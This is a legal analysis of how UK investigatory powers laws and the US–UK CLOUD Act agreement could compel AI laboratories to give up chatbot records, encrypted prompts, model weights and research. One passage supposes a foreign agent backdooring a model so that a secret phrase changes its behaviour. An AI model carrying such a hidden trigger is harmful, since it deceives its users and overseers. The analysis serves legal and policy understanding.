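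The same limits apply when the Home Secretary asks a court to enforce secrecy or the freeze on changes during a review. But the duty of secrecy also binds a company's staff as individuals, so a court could order an employee in London to keep quiet about a notice even if the court had no power over the employer in California. Only the company has a duty to carry out the notice.

The Home Office knew about the gap for equipment interference and described it in its notes on the 2024 Act when explaining why Parliament was extending overseas enforcement to data retention notices. Parliament did not change the rule on equipment interference. The Home Office did not say why in the notes, but one likely reason is that a foreign company that helped British officials hack a device could be committing a crime in its own country.

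| | DeepMind Technologies Limited | Google in the United States | US laboratory with a London branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an operator? | Arguably, through systems it controls in or from the UK | Yes | Yes, if it has a public chatbot |
| Does it pass the 10,000-person threshold? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot is popular |
| Could a court enforce a notice about targeted communications data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
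| Could a court enforce a notice about interception? | Only if the company is not exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Could a court enforce a notice about equipment interference? | Only if the company is not exempt | No | Probably not |
| Could a court enforce a notice about bulk communications data? | Yes | No | Probably not |

A British court has power over DeepMind Technologies, but that company is probably exempt from obligations about equipment interference. Google in the United States is not exempt, but a British court could not enforce those obligations against it. To impose them through an enforceable notice, the Home Secretary would have to find a British company in the Google group that provides a telecommunications service to more than 10,000 persons, or persuade a court that DeepMind Technologies provides one.

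A laboratory could lose this protection through an ordinary business decision. If it began serving its British users through a London company, perhaps because business customers wanted a British supplier, that company would be in the UK and could soon exceed the threshold. A British research company could also exceed it by launching a popular public tool under its own name.

The Home Secretary might instead combine several obligations in one notice, such as requiring an American laboratory to support both interception and equipment interference. Section 255(11) covers a notice that "relates to any of the following", and interception is on the list. A literal reader could therefore conclude that a court may enforce the whole notice.

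The laboratory would answer that Parliament cannot have meant the limit to depend on whether officials used one document or two. The code supports this argument because it sets out enforcement separately for each type of warrant. The laboratory's reading seems better, but the wording is loose enough for ministers to argue for the other one.

The Act does not define "a person in the United Kingdom", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an American company with a London branch. The Home Secretary could argue that a company with a permanent office in London is present in both countries. But section 255(6) lets officials deliver a notice to "a person outside the United Kingdom" at that person's "principal office within the United Kingdom", so the drafters evidently thought that a company could have a British office and still be outside the country. If so, opening a branch does not expose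 an American laboratory to court orders about equipment interference, although it does give officials an address where they can deliver a notice.

Notification notices may be harder still to enforce abroad. Section 258A allows the Home Secretary to go to court over them but does not mention companies outside the UK. The Act had a similar omission for retention notices until 2024, when Parliament amended it so that courts could enforce them overseas. An American laboratory could argue that Parliament would have done the same for notification notices if it had wanted them enforced overseas. If that is right, the laboratory would have a duty to warn the Home Secretary before encrypting its users' chats, but a British court could not enforce that duty.

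Even where the Act allows an injunction, its effect depends on what the company has in Britain. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the court can fine it and order the seizure of its British assets, including its shares in a British subsidiary. American courts do not usually enforce other countries' surveillance laws, so a laboratory with no British assets could ignore the order with few immediate consequences. A laboratory with hundreds of staff in London, a long lease and many British customers would have far more to lose. It might comply even with a notice that no court could enforce, to stay on good terms with the government.

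The Home Office considered stronger enforcement powers while preparing the 2024 Act but dropped the idea. It concluded that the existing options were strong and that a workable notice was in both sides' interests.

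## Prompts, chat records and encrypted AI services

The closest parallel to Apple's notice would be a notice covering chatbot conversations. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and a year of stored conversations can reveal as much about someone as a phone backup. A laboratory usually holds several kinds of record about each user, and British investigators need different authority for each.

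### Which records need which authority

| Record | Authority | What a notice could require the laboratory to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Live prompts and answers | Interception warrant | Copy one account's exchanges in close to real time |
| Stored conversations | Interception warrant, equipment interference warrant or court order | Supply a named user's history in readable form |
| Uploaded files | As for conversations | Supply the files along with the conversation |
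| Account and usage records | Communications data authorisation | Supply names, payment details, log-in times and internet addresses |
| Logs of an agent acting for a user | Depends on the entry | Separate the addresses the agent contacted from what it sent |

A notice can only require a company to prepare for warrants and authorisations under the Act, not for court orders that the police obtain under other laws.

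A laboratory that copies a live prompt to an intelligence agency would have only a weak argument that nobody has intercepted it. The laboratory is the prompt's intended recipient, but the agency is neither the sender nor the recipient.

Stored conversations that a user can reopen are much like webmail, which an interception warrant covers. If the laboratory has copied a conversation into a separate training dataset, it is less clear that the copy is still "stored in or by the system" that carried it. Investigators who wanted that copy would be safer with an equipment interference warrant or a court order.

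No notice can require a laboratory to keep everyone's conversations in case investigators need them later. Data retention notices cover only communications data, not the content of conversations, so investigators with a warrant cannot recover a chat that the laboratory has already deleted.

The *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) divides communications data into entity data and events data. Entity data describes a person, device or account, and for a chatbot it would include the subscriber's name and payment details. Events data records something that happened on the network at a particular time, such as a log-in or the amount of data a user uploaded. Events data is more intrusive, and investigators can obtain it for a narrower range of crimes.

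Several of the code's examples can be applied to chatbots. The subject line of an email is content, so the title that a chatbot gives a conversation is probably content too. A person's politics or religion, entered in an optional profile, is not communications data, and the same should be true of facts that a chatbot stores about its user. Police who obtain a user's password under an authorisation are not allowed to log in with it to read the chats.

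Agents' logs are harder to classify. When a user asks an agent to book a train and email the itinerary to a friend, the agent works from the laboratory's servers, so the user's broadband company sees only a connection to the laboratory. Only the laboratory has a full record of which sites the agent visited and what it typed there. The times and server addresses are events data, while the email and the booking details are content. The agent may also write notes to itself as it works. If these never leave one machine, they may not be communications, and investigators would then need a court order or an equipment interference warrant, which can cover "other information".

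### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024.

| Company and period | Account and usage data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
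| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 requests for other data, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests, which concerned eight accounts, and for seven of its 20 other requests.

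These totals combine all countries, so the British share is unknown. They would not include a technical capability notice, because it is not itself a request for any user's data. Both companies promise to tell users about requests unless the law forbids it, but British law forbids companies from revealing an interception warrant.

### Why British requests go to American companies

British investigators who want someone's ChatGPT conversations have to deal with an American company. Under OpenAI's data request policy (2026), its Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, neither of which includes Britain, and its American company serves most others. Google moved its British users from its Irish company to its American one in 2020.

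The Stored Communications Act, a US law, prohibits American service providers from giving the content of communications to a foreign government. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle requests to preserve data under this law, which suggests they think it applies to chatbots. British police used to have to ask the US government to obtain the content under a treaty, which often took many months. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allowed a faster route for countries that sign an agreement with the United States, and Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022.

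The *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), published by the US Department of Justice, covers any private company that lets the public use computers to communicate or to process or store data. A chatbot company fits this description more easily than it fits the British definition of a telecommunications operator.

Suppose a minister and a Judicial Commissioner approve an interception warrant for a suspect's chatbot account. A designated British authority checks that the warrant complies with the agreement, certifies it and sends it directly to the company in California. The company can raise objections with that authority and then with its American counterpart, which can decide that the agreement does not apply. Unless it does so, the company can hand over the conversations without breaking US law.

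The agreement removes the American obstacle but does not oblige the company to comply. Any duty to do so comes from British law.

British agencies can use this route only to investigate crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and each order must identify a specific person, account or device. They may not target US citizens or permanent residents anywhere, or anyone in the United States. If an American student in London asked a chatbot for help with a bombing, British police would therefore have to use the slower treaty instead of the agreement. Britain's protection depends on location, so American agencies may not target anyone in Britain but may target a British citizen in Spain.

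American companies also count as protected persons, and the agreement excludes data from any account that a protected person uses or controls. If a London employee of an American bank uses a chatbot through the bank's business account, the bank probably controls that account, so the agreement would not cover the conversations. This could leave a large gap in coverage for a laboratory that sells mainly to businesses.

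*The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) explains that the US Justice Department approved the use of only three British powers under the agreement: targeted interception warrants, targeted requests for communications data, and overseas production orders. Equipment interference warrants are not included. A British judge makes an overseas production order to obtain stored data for use as evidence. Police who want to show a jury someone's chat history would normally need one, because British courts rarely admit intercepted material in criminal trials.

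By October 2024, British agencies had made 20,142 requests under the agreement and American agencies had made 63, according to *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (2025) by Salgado, who once ran Google's work on law enforcement requests. All but 37 of the British requests used the Investigatory Powers Act. Salgado describes most of them as wiretaps, but Deedman and Propp point out that interception warrants also cover stored messages and that some companies can supply only those.

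That is about 5,000 British requests every six months. OpenAI's six-month count is only 146 content requests from all countries, though it may leave out secret warrants. Under the code, notices are expected to go mainly to companies that must repeatedly act on warrants, so the Home Secretary would struggle to justify giving one to an AI laboratory on these numbers. If requests to OpenAI keep growing tenfold every 18 months, they will soon be too numerous for that argument to hold.

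### How confidential inference works

A laboratory can normally read prompts because its servers decrypt them before the model runs. Confidential inference runs the model without letting the laboratory's staff see the readable text. Apple introduced a large system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for iPhones and other devices in 2024. WhatsApp began using Private Processing, a similar system, for its AI features in 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute for its Pixel phones that November. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, followed that winter.

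The systems differ in detail, but a typical request goes through these steps:

1. A server starts the AI software in a protected area that the server's own administrators cannot look into.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it, using a key that the chip's maker vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, comes with a public encryption key. The matching private key never leaves the protected area.
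3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If the fingerprint is missing, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it, often through another company's relay that hides the user's internet address.
5. The software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer for the phone and discards the readable text.

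To varying degrees, the companies also let outside researchers examine the software in the log to check that it does not store or leak prompts.

End-to-end encrypted messaging protects users more strongly than confidential inference does, because the company's servers never decrypt a message. With confidential inference, a readable prompt exists for a few seconds on a machine in a data centre, and the user relies on the hardware to stop anyone else from reading it. In 2025, academic researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that attaches to a server's memory and can extract the keys behind some chip makers' attestations. An attacker needs physical access to the server to use the device. Few outsiders have that access, but the data centre's owner does.

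### Whether a notice could require a way in

A technical capability notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption only if the encryption was applied by or for that company. Apple can argue that its customers' devices apply the encryption themselves. A laboratory with an encrypted AI service would find this argument harder to make if the Home Secretary required it to be able to supply a named user's prompts in readable form, because its own servers decrypt the prompts and its own software controls what happens to them next.

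The laboratory could comply by changing the server software to copy a chosen user's prompts. But phones would reject the new version until the laboratory added it to the public log, where researchers might find the copying function. The laboratory could instead update its app to skip this check, although researchers examine apps too. Either change would be hard to keep secret, and every user would have to trust the laboratory to copy only a suspect's prompts. The laboratory might be able to extract the keys by attacking its own chips, but a court would be unlikely to call that "reasonably practicable".

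An AI laboratory could comply with a technical capability notice most easily by withdrawing its encrypted service from Britain, as Apple did with Advanced Data Protection, and running British users' prompts on ordinary servers.

The Regulations do not let a minister ban a feature, but a laboratory required to keep the ability to read prompts could not offer only a service that prevents it from reading them. Apple's second claim, about regulating the security that companies offer, raises a similar question about whether ministers can use section 253 in this way. If Apple wins that claim, a notice probably could not stop a laboratory from adopting confidential inference.

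If Apple loses, a laboratory could still argue that a notice was disproportionate. Its case would be stronger than Apple's in one respect, because a service that discards each prompt has no history to hand over, while an iCloud backup can contain years of messages and photos. A warrant could capture only what the suspect typed afterwards. If the suspect's phone keeps the old conversations, investigators could try to hack the phone instead. Apple announced no change to Private Cloud Compute in Britain when it withdrew Advanced Data Protection. Perhaps the notice did not cover it, or officials thought prompts that are not stored were not worth a dispute.

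The government's best argument would be about child abuse. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026). Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known images. A laboratory could run the same check inside the protected area and refuse the upload, but it could not report the user without an exception to the rule that no readable data leaves that area. If the large chatbots adopted confidential inference without such an exception, many of these reports would stop. Officials could reasonably call that a serious loss, even though a tool for reading one suspect's prompts would not replace the reports.

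### Encryption under the US–UK agreement

American law gives a laboratory limited protection against a technical capability notice. The CLOUD Act bars data-access agreements made under it from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data, and the articles of the US–UK agreement do not mention encryption. The US Justice Department calls the provision "encryption neutral". According to Deedman and Propp, the department told Congress that a notice has effect only under British law. On this view, a notice does not breach the agreement, and once a laboratory can read its users' prompts, the agreement allows the laboratory to send them to Britain.

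Salgado and Propp (2025), in *Patching the U.K.’s Zero-Day Security Exploit*, object that Congress meant to protect companies' freedom to encrypt. They compare the provision with the CLOUD Act's rule that foreign orders may not infringe freedom of speech, which nobody takes as a sign that the United States is neutral about free speech. They are probably right about what Congress wanted, but the Justice Department's reading fits the words better. The provision restricts only what an agreement can create, and Britain's power to give notices dates from 2016, before any agreement existed.

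Salgado and Propp suggest a remedy that needs no new law. Article 12.3 lets either government exclude a category of orders after an unresolved dispute. Washington could use it to exclude orders to any American company under a British notice. British agencies would then lose direct access to all of that company's user data, including data it had never encrypted. That would strongly deter a notice to Google, which holds millions of British email accounts, but would be a weak deterrent for Anthropic, which received only 22 requests for content or account data worldwide in the second half of 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Leverage the CLOUD Act to Protect Encryption* goes further, arguing that the United States should leave the agreement unless Britain withdraws its order to Apple. Either country can leave with a month's notice.

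In April 2025, the Home Office rejected calls to renegotiate the agreement. A spokesperson told Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) that the department's powers do not give immediate access to personal data and that the agreement protects US citizens. Both points are accurate, but neither addresses Gabbard's objection about weakened encryption.

### Could an assistant have to gather new information?

A notice might also cover information that a service does not yet collect. All three schedules of the Regulations can require a company to "modify" its systems, and a company could modify an AI assistant on someone's phone to collect a great deal of information.

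Some of the changes a notice could require would be fairly modest. If a suspect has turned off chat history, a warrant can still require the laboratory to copy each new exchange as it happens. The laboratory already receives the suspect's messages, and interception does not depend on whether it would have kept them. A notice could therefore require the laboratory to be able to copy these exchanges.

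Switching on the microphone when the suspect is not using the assistant would go much further. The interception schedule could not support this, because it allows only modifications necessary for intercepting communications, and two people talking across a kitchen table are not using a telecommunication system. The equipment interference schedule is broader because it covers a capability to obtain "any other information". Section 99 of the Act allows an equipment interference warrant to cover listening to a person's activities as well as their communications. The Home Secretary could therefore argue that the laboratory must be able to turn on a named user's microphone once it receives a warrant.

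The wording supports that argument. The laboratory's best reply is probably the practical one that phones show a light or symbol when an app uses the microphone, and the app's maker cannot normally hide it.

Officials might instead want the assistant to question the suspect, for example about where he is staying tonight. An interception warrant would cover his answer, but asking the question is not interception. It is closer to the work of an undercover officer or an informant, which the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* governs separately, and a technical capability notice cannot support authorisations under that Act. The Home Secretary could reply that changing the assistant's instructions is interference with equipment, since the instructions are data on a server. A court would probably want clearer words from Parliament before it let a minister require a company to use its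 product this way.

American laboratories have two further protections that a British company with a popular assistant would lack. First, a British court cannot enforce a notice about equipment interference against a company abroad. Second, the US–UK agreement does not cover equipment interference warrants, so US law could still forbid the laboratory from handing over data collected through its assistant.

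## Model weights and unpublished research

The Act's main powers fit chatbot conversations reasonably well because those conversations are communications. A model's weights are the laboratory's own file, and nobody sends them as a message. Equipment interference, or hacking, fits weights best because it is not limited to communications.

No British lawyer, judge or official appears to have publicly discussed whether a notice or warrant could make a laboratory hand over weights. Official accounts of the Act concentrate on other material. An independent review that the UK government published in 2023 introduces the Act as a set of powers to obtain communications and data about them. In a paper supporting Britain's status under an American executive order on surveillance and privacy, the UK government discussed compelling British organisations to disclose personal data. Responding to a government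 consultation, Privacy International (2023) came closer to the subject by concentrating on the equipment interference powers that notices may contain. Any answer about weights is therefore an inference from the Act, the Regulations and a few court decisions on other subjects.

### The argument for compelled access

The strongest argument that a notice could help to compel a copy of the weights has five steps.

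| Step | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The laboratory is a telecommunications operator that serves more than 10,000 persons | Section 261, regulation 4(3) | Follows from the text for a company with a popular chatbot |
| 2. A warrant can authorise officials to obtain weights from the laboratory's equipment | Sections 99 and 101 | The wording covers weights, but an owner handing over its own file may not be "interference" |
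| 3. A notice can require the laboratory to be ready to supply and decrypt them | Schedule 3 | Probably right on the wording, but untested |
| 4. The laboratory must take every reasonably practicable step to help | Section 128 | Follows from the text, but a court can enforce it only in the UK |
| 5. A minister and a judge find a copy necessary and proportionate | Sections 102 and 108 | Conjecture, because it depends on the facts |

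The American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini satisfy step 1. DeepMind's British company probably does not, because it is probably below the threshold.

### What a warrant can cover

Under section 99, a warrant may authorise interference with "any equipment" to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information". Model weights are computer data, and so are information in the ordinary sense. They may also be equipment data, which includes data that enables a system or service to function. A chatbot cannot work without its weights.

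A laboratory could reply that "information" means something officials can learn from, such as a letter or a recording, and that weights are more like a machine. Section 99(4) slightly supports this, because its examples of obtaining information are monitoring, observing, listening and recording. But those are only examples, and nothing in section 99 requires that a person be able to read what officials obtain. A power to hack computers would also be much less useful if it excluded software.

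Section 101 lists what a warrant may relate to, beginning with equipment "belonging to, used by or in the possession of" a person or organisation. The words "used by" matter for DeepMind's British company because its research probably runs on servers that other Alphabet companies own. The UK government's *Equipment interference code of practice (accessible)* (2025) allows a warrant to target a company without naming any of its staff. Officials must justify targeting the whole company instead of a few people who work there.

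Two of the code's examples concern what an organisation makes. In one, an agency hacks an organisation suspected of obtaining material for a country under United Nations sanctions, and finds that the material could only be for nuclear production. In the other, an agency hacks a hostile country's military base to follow its weapons research. Officials therefore already treat the power as covering technical research. But the targets are a suspect and an enemy, and nobody asks either of them to help.

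### Whether handing over a file is "interference"

The Act does not define interference. The code's examples include downloading data from an unattended phone, logging in with someone else's password and exploiting a flaw in software. In all of them, officials get into equipment without the owner's permission, whereas an engineer who copies her employer's file on its instructions has that permission.

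Iljadica and Scott (2016), in *Intellectual Property and National Security*, discuss the word "interference" in an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994. They explain that the state needs legal authority only for an act that would otherwise be a wrong, and that an act that wrongs nobody is not an interference. On this view, a laboratory does not commit an interference by copying its own weights. Similarly, under the code, an agency does not need a warrant to test a company's defences with the company's informed consent.

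The Home Secretary could answer that a company acting under a legal order has not consented. Section 126 also lets an agency act "through, or together with" other people, and the assistance those people give includes disclosing what they obtain under the warrant. Schedule 3 can require a company to be able "to ensure the obtaining of" information, so Parliament evidently expected companies to obtain some of it themselves.

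An agency could also avoid the problem by copying the file itself. The warrant could authorise GCHQ to log in to the laboratory's storage, and the laboratory would only have to supply a password and switch off the alarms. A laboratory compelled to give up its password has not given informed consent to the access, so this would be interference even on the narrow view.

The laboratory's better argument is that if ordering an owner to hand over a file counts as interference, the Act contains a secret power to demand almost any digital file from any telecommunications operator. Nearly every employer with a computer network is arguably an operator, so officials could use the power to demand a brewery's recipes. Parliament has passed other laws for getting material from its owner, such as the police powers of search and seizure in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A court would hesitate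 to find a much wider power in provisions about hacking.

The code also sets a lower expectation for operators, whose typical assistance it describes as providing infrastructure or technical details of the equipment. That description suits a phone company helping officials reach a customer's device. But the code states that assistance may go beyond this, and section 128 makes no exception for an operator that is itself the target.

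A court might well accept the laboratory's objection to an order to send officials a copy of the weights, but would be less likely to accept it if the order were to let them in. The objection might therefore change how officials carried out a warrant without stopping them from getting the weights.

### Whether the Regulations stop at communication services

Schedule 3 of *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* does not require the equipment to be part of a communications service. Only paragraph 11, on warning the Home Secretary about changes, mentions telecommunications services and systems. Section 253 of the Act likewise allows regulations about "apparatus owned or operated by" an operator, without specifying what the apparatus must be for. It requires obligations to be reasonable, but this does not limit what can be sought under the warrants.

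The laboratory's best reply relies on the UK government's code, which treats many businesses as operators only "in respect of some of their operations". The laboratory could argue that it is an operator when it runs a chatbot but not when it trains models.

Section 261 of the Act defines an operator as a person, and section 128 imposes its duty on the operator without limiting it to the communications side of the business. The code separates that side from the rest of the company, but it cannot change what the Act means. A judge who found the wider reading alarming might still adopt the code's approach.

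Even if a judge did, the limit would protect only some copies. The servers that answer users' questions are part of the service, and they hold the weights of every released model. The limit would matter most for an unreleased model that exists only on research machines, which could well be the one officials wanted.

Decryption would be less contentious than it is for Apple, because a laboratory that encrypts its own weights has clearly applied the protection itself and must hold the keys to run the model.

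### What the notice adds to the duty to help

When an intelligence agency gives an operator a copy of an equipment interference warrant, section 128, as originally enacted, requires the operator to take every reasonably practicable step the agency specifies. When the police obtain the warrant, only officers from five bodies, including the National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan Police, can impose this duty, and a minister must first approve the steps.

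The duty to help with a warrant does not depend on a notice, and the 10,000-person exemption does not apply to it. If DeepMind's British company is an operator, it could therefore be exempt from a notice about weights but still have to help with a warrant. It would have to do only what it reasonably could. That might be very little if Google in the United States controlled every copy of the weights, although some researchers in London may have enough access to copy a file.

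A notice matters when a laboratory has made its weights hard to copy. For example, a laboratory might split the file among many machines, encrypt each part and require approval from three people in different countries before anyone can export it. If officials then served a warrant and allowed a week to produce a copy, the laboratory could say that it was unable to do so in time, which might be a valid reason for not complying if it had not been given a notice.

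If a notice had already required a faster means of export, the laboratory could not rely on its failure to build one, because section 128(6) requires a court to ask what would have been practicable if the laboratory had complied. In practice, such a notice would make the laboratory maintain a way around its own defences against theft.

Section 190 applies the same duty to bulk equipment interference. Bulk warrants are poorly suited to obtaining model weights, because their main purpose must be to obtain material about people outside the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man).

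A court can enforce the duty in section 128 only against a person in the UK, but it can enforce a notice about interception against a person abroad. This gives a minister a reason to consider interception instead of equipment interference. When a laboratory sends weights from one data centre to another, the transfer is literally a communication "between things", and copying it on the way would be interception. No official has publicly proposed this. A judge would probably see it as a way around the limit on equipment interference, but the Act's definitions do not clearly prevent it.

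### The grounds for a warrant

A minister may issue an equipment interference warrant to an intelligence agency on three grounds under section 102:

- national security
- preventing or detecting serious crime
- the economic well-being of the UK, so far as it is also relevant to national security

Under section 102(6), interference justified on the economic ground must also be necessary for obtaining information about "the acts or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". A minister who wanted to give Gemini's weights to British companies so that they could compete with Google could not meet this condition. Weights show what a company has built, but very little about what anyone abroad has done or plans to do. A government lawyer might argue that building a model is one of an American company's "acts", but that would be a strained reading.

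The national security ground has no such condition and does not require the target to be a threat. The Act also does not define national security. Section 102 is worded broadly enough for a minister to argue that Britain needs its own copy of a frontier model to defend its networks, and that taking one is therefore "in the interests of national security".

The warrant must also be proportionate, and a request for weights would meet most resistance on this point. Under the UK government's code, an interference is not proportionate if officials could reasonably obtain the material by less intrusive means. They must also consider the interference with the target's property and any effect on other people's security. Officials could query a model through the laboratory's servers or examine it on the laboratory's premises, so they would have to explain why they needed a copy of the weights instead.

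Section 129 offers some protection once an agency has obtained material. The agency must make only as many copies as it needs, store them securely and destroy them once it has no grounds for keeping them. But it may keep material that is "likely to become" necessary, which could justify holding a model for years.

As enacted in 2016, the section also defines "copy" oddly, as one that identifies the material as having come from a warrant. This makes sense for an intelligence report that quotes a suspect's emails. But a duplicate file of weights would carry no such label, so on a literal reading the agency would not have to destroy it. Parliament can hardly have intended that, and a court would probably try to avoid the result.

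### Trade secrets and the right to property

The closest precedent concerns section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise interference with "any property". In *Privacy International and Greennet & Others v Secretary of State* (2016), the claimants argued that this meant only physical property. They accepted that an agency could infringe copyright while hacking a computer, but said a minister could not authorise an infringement on its own. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal saw "no justification whatever" for that distinction and held that the section also covers intangible property.

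The dispute arose from a leaked 2008 GCHQ document. Iljadica and Scott describe it as a request to renew a warrant for modifying and reverse engineering commercial software, partly to maintain the agency's "technical knowledge base". GCHQ was not investigating the software's makers, and some of the work was not preparation for any particular operation. The document is the best evidence that British officials have used a warrant to override a company's rights in its technology for the sake of their own capabilities. But GCHQ already had the software, and the warrant did not require anyone to hand over source code.

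A section 5 warrant under the 1994 Act makes an agency's own actions lawful but puts no duty on the company, and a technical capability notice cannot support it. The warrant would therefore not help a minister who needed the laboratory's cooperation, though it might help an agency that wanted to take the weights secretly. The 2016 Act requires intelligence agencies to use an equipment interference warrant for hacking that has a British connection and would otherwise be a crime, if the aim is to obtain communications, private information or equipment data. If weights are none of these, an agency could argue that it may use section 5 instead. The text of section 5 that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal quoted requires a minister's decision but not a judge's.

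In January 2021, the High Court took a stricter view of another part of section 5. It ruled that GCHQ and MI5 could not use "general warrants" to hack large numbers of devices, according to Computer Weekly's *Government use of general warrants to authorise computer and phone hacking*. UK Human Rights Blog's *General Warrants to Hack Computers Unlawful* (2021) reports that the case went ahead only because the Supreme Court had decided, by four to three, that the High Court could review the Tribunal's rulings.

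English judges have objected to general warrants since the eighteenth century because such warrants let officials choose their own targets. That objection would not apply to a warrant for one named company's weights. The judgment still helps a laboratory a little, because it confirms that judges may interpret broad wording in a security law narrowly when that wording threatens a basic right.

A court is unlikely to hold that "any other information" excludes all trade secrets, because an agency then could not copy missile designs from a company that was selling them to a hostile state. A court could more plausibly hold that Parliament did not authorise the state to take a law-abiding company's secrets for the state's own use.

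The rest of the Act gives that limit some support. It adds safeguards for the private information of members of legislatures, legally privileged material and journalists' sources, but none for commercial secrets. It requires the government to contribute to a company's costs of helping, but not to pay for what officials take. By contrast, the Patents Act 1977 expressly lets government departments use private inventions without the owner's consent, and provides for payment. Iljadica and Scott point out, however, that the department need not tell the owner if doing so would be against the public interest. If Parliament had wanted the 2016 Act to let the state take private technology, one would expect the Act to contain similar rules.

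The government could argue instead that Parliament listed the kinds of material that needed extra protection and left out trade secrets, so a minister has to consider trade secrets only when assessing proportionality. Section 99(11) also makes anything done in accordance with a warrant "lawful for all purposes", which would defeat claims for breach of copyright or confidence.

The European Convention on Human Rights separately protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, and the code accepts that equipment interference may engage this right. It is less certain that weights are possessions. Courts treat copyright as a possession, but training software produces weights without a human author, so copyright may not protect them. A laboratory would probably rely on confidentiality instead. Iljadica and Scott find some case law that treats confidential information as property because of its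 economic value, but they consider its status as property uncertain.

Even if weights are possessions, the government would have a reasonable defence. Iljadica and Scott expect courts to regard an infringement of intellectual property as control of a possession, which a state can justify more easily than taking it away. That view would fit this case, because the laboratory would still have its file. They also expect judges to be slow to disagree with ministers about national security.

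Much of the value of model weights comes from nobody else having them. If the government used its copy to avoid paying for the model, or gave it to another company, the laboratory could argue that it had lost most of what it owned without compensation. It would have a much weaker case if an agency examined the file for a month and then deleted it.

### Three cases

Suppose MI5 believes that a hostile state is using a laboratory's chatbot to plan attacks on British power stations. National security clearly covers the investigation, but a copy of the weights would not be necessary for it. The weights would not show who had used the model or what they had asked, because ordinary use does not change the weights. Account records and stored conversations would show this, and officials can obtain those with other warrants and authorisations.

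The minister would have a better case if intelligence suggested that a foreign agent at the laboratory had tampered with the model's training so that a secret phrase made it behave differently. Officials would then have to examine the model itself, which the wording of sections 99 and 102 covers. They could normally do this on the laboratory's own computers. A warrant for a copy might be proportionate if the laboratory refused to cooperate or its managers were under suspicion. That is conjecture, since no decision by a Judicial Commissioner on anything similar is public.

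Suppose thieves steal the weights and store them on servers rented from a British cloud company. The thieves are the suspects and the cloud company is the operator, which is the usual arrangement under the Act. The thieves' use of the servers is enough for section 101, and stealing a file that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to produce would almost certainly be serious crime. A notice could have required the cloud company to be able to copy a named customer's storage and remove any encryption the company itself had applied. The laboratory would probably welcome this. This is the only one of the three cases in which the power to copy the weights follows fairly directly from the text.

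Investigators might not need a full copy. The laboratory could give them a short digital fingerprint of its file, and they could check whether anything in the thieves' storage matched. If the thieves had retrained the model, the fingerprint would no longer match, and investigators might have to copy the thieves' file to compare it with the original.

However, the warrant would not authorise them to delete the thieves' copy. Under the UK government's code, interfering with equipment for a purpose other than obtaining information needs a different authority. In the code's example, an agency needs an equipment interference warrant to copy a security camera's footage to follow a suspect, but not to disable the camera. An agency would therefore need an equipment interference warrant to copy the stolen weights and another authority, such as a warrant under the 1994 Act, to then wipe the server.

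In the third case, the government simply wants to own a frontier model. The economic ground is unavailable, so the minister would have to rely on national security. The minister might also cite section 101(1)(g), under which warrants can relate to equipment that "may be" used to develop hacking capabilities. If the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the servers that run it arguably fit that description. But under the code, such a warrant must still be necessary on one of the usual grounds, and its benefits must outweigh the interference with property.

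The government could buy access to the model, license it or use it by agreement. If it took the model under a hacking warrant instead, it would need a new copy every few months, because frontier models go out of date quickly. A Judicial Commissioner who approved this would be letting a minister use a hacking warrant for procurement. In peacetime a Commissioner would probably refuse, though this is conjecture, because nothing in the text expressly forbids it. Refusal would be much less certain if Britain were at war and the laboratory had cut off the government's access, because the alternatives would no longer be available.

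### Research notes, training code and vulnerability findings

Research notes are legally easier to obtain than weights, because a written account of an experiment is clearly information and many notes are also communications. If a researcher emails her results to a colleague, an interception warrant can cover both the message and the copy on the server. With such a warrant, officials could avoid the dispute about whether handing over a file is interference, and could enforce a notice against an American laboratory.

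Officials would still need a reason for wanting a researcher's notes. Evidence that she was selling secrets to a foreign intelligence service would be enough, but a general wish to keep up with the field probably would not. A warrant also covers only what exists or what officials can observe. Neither section 128 nor Schedule 3 requires a researcher to explain her notes, write a report or repeat an experiment for the government.

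Training code is the software a laboratory uses to produce its models. A minister could rely on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's ruling more directly for training code than for weights, because copyright clearly protects computer programs and the claimants' example was interference with software. The code alone would be less useful than the weights, since nobody can produce a frontier model from it without the training data and an enormous amount of computing. Together with the weights, it would make the model much easier to retrain.

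Vulnerability findings are the most likely of the three to interest an intelligence agency. A laboratory that uses its models to search for software flaws may hold details of many that the makers have not yet fixed. An agency could use these details to protect government systems or to break into other people's. The findings are clearly information, and the laboratory's servers fit section 101(1)(g) well because a list of unfixed flaws is what someone needs to develop hacking tools.

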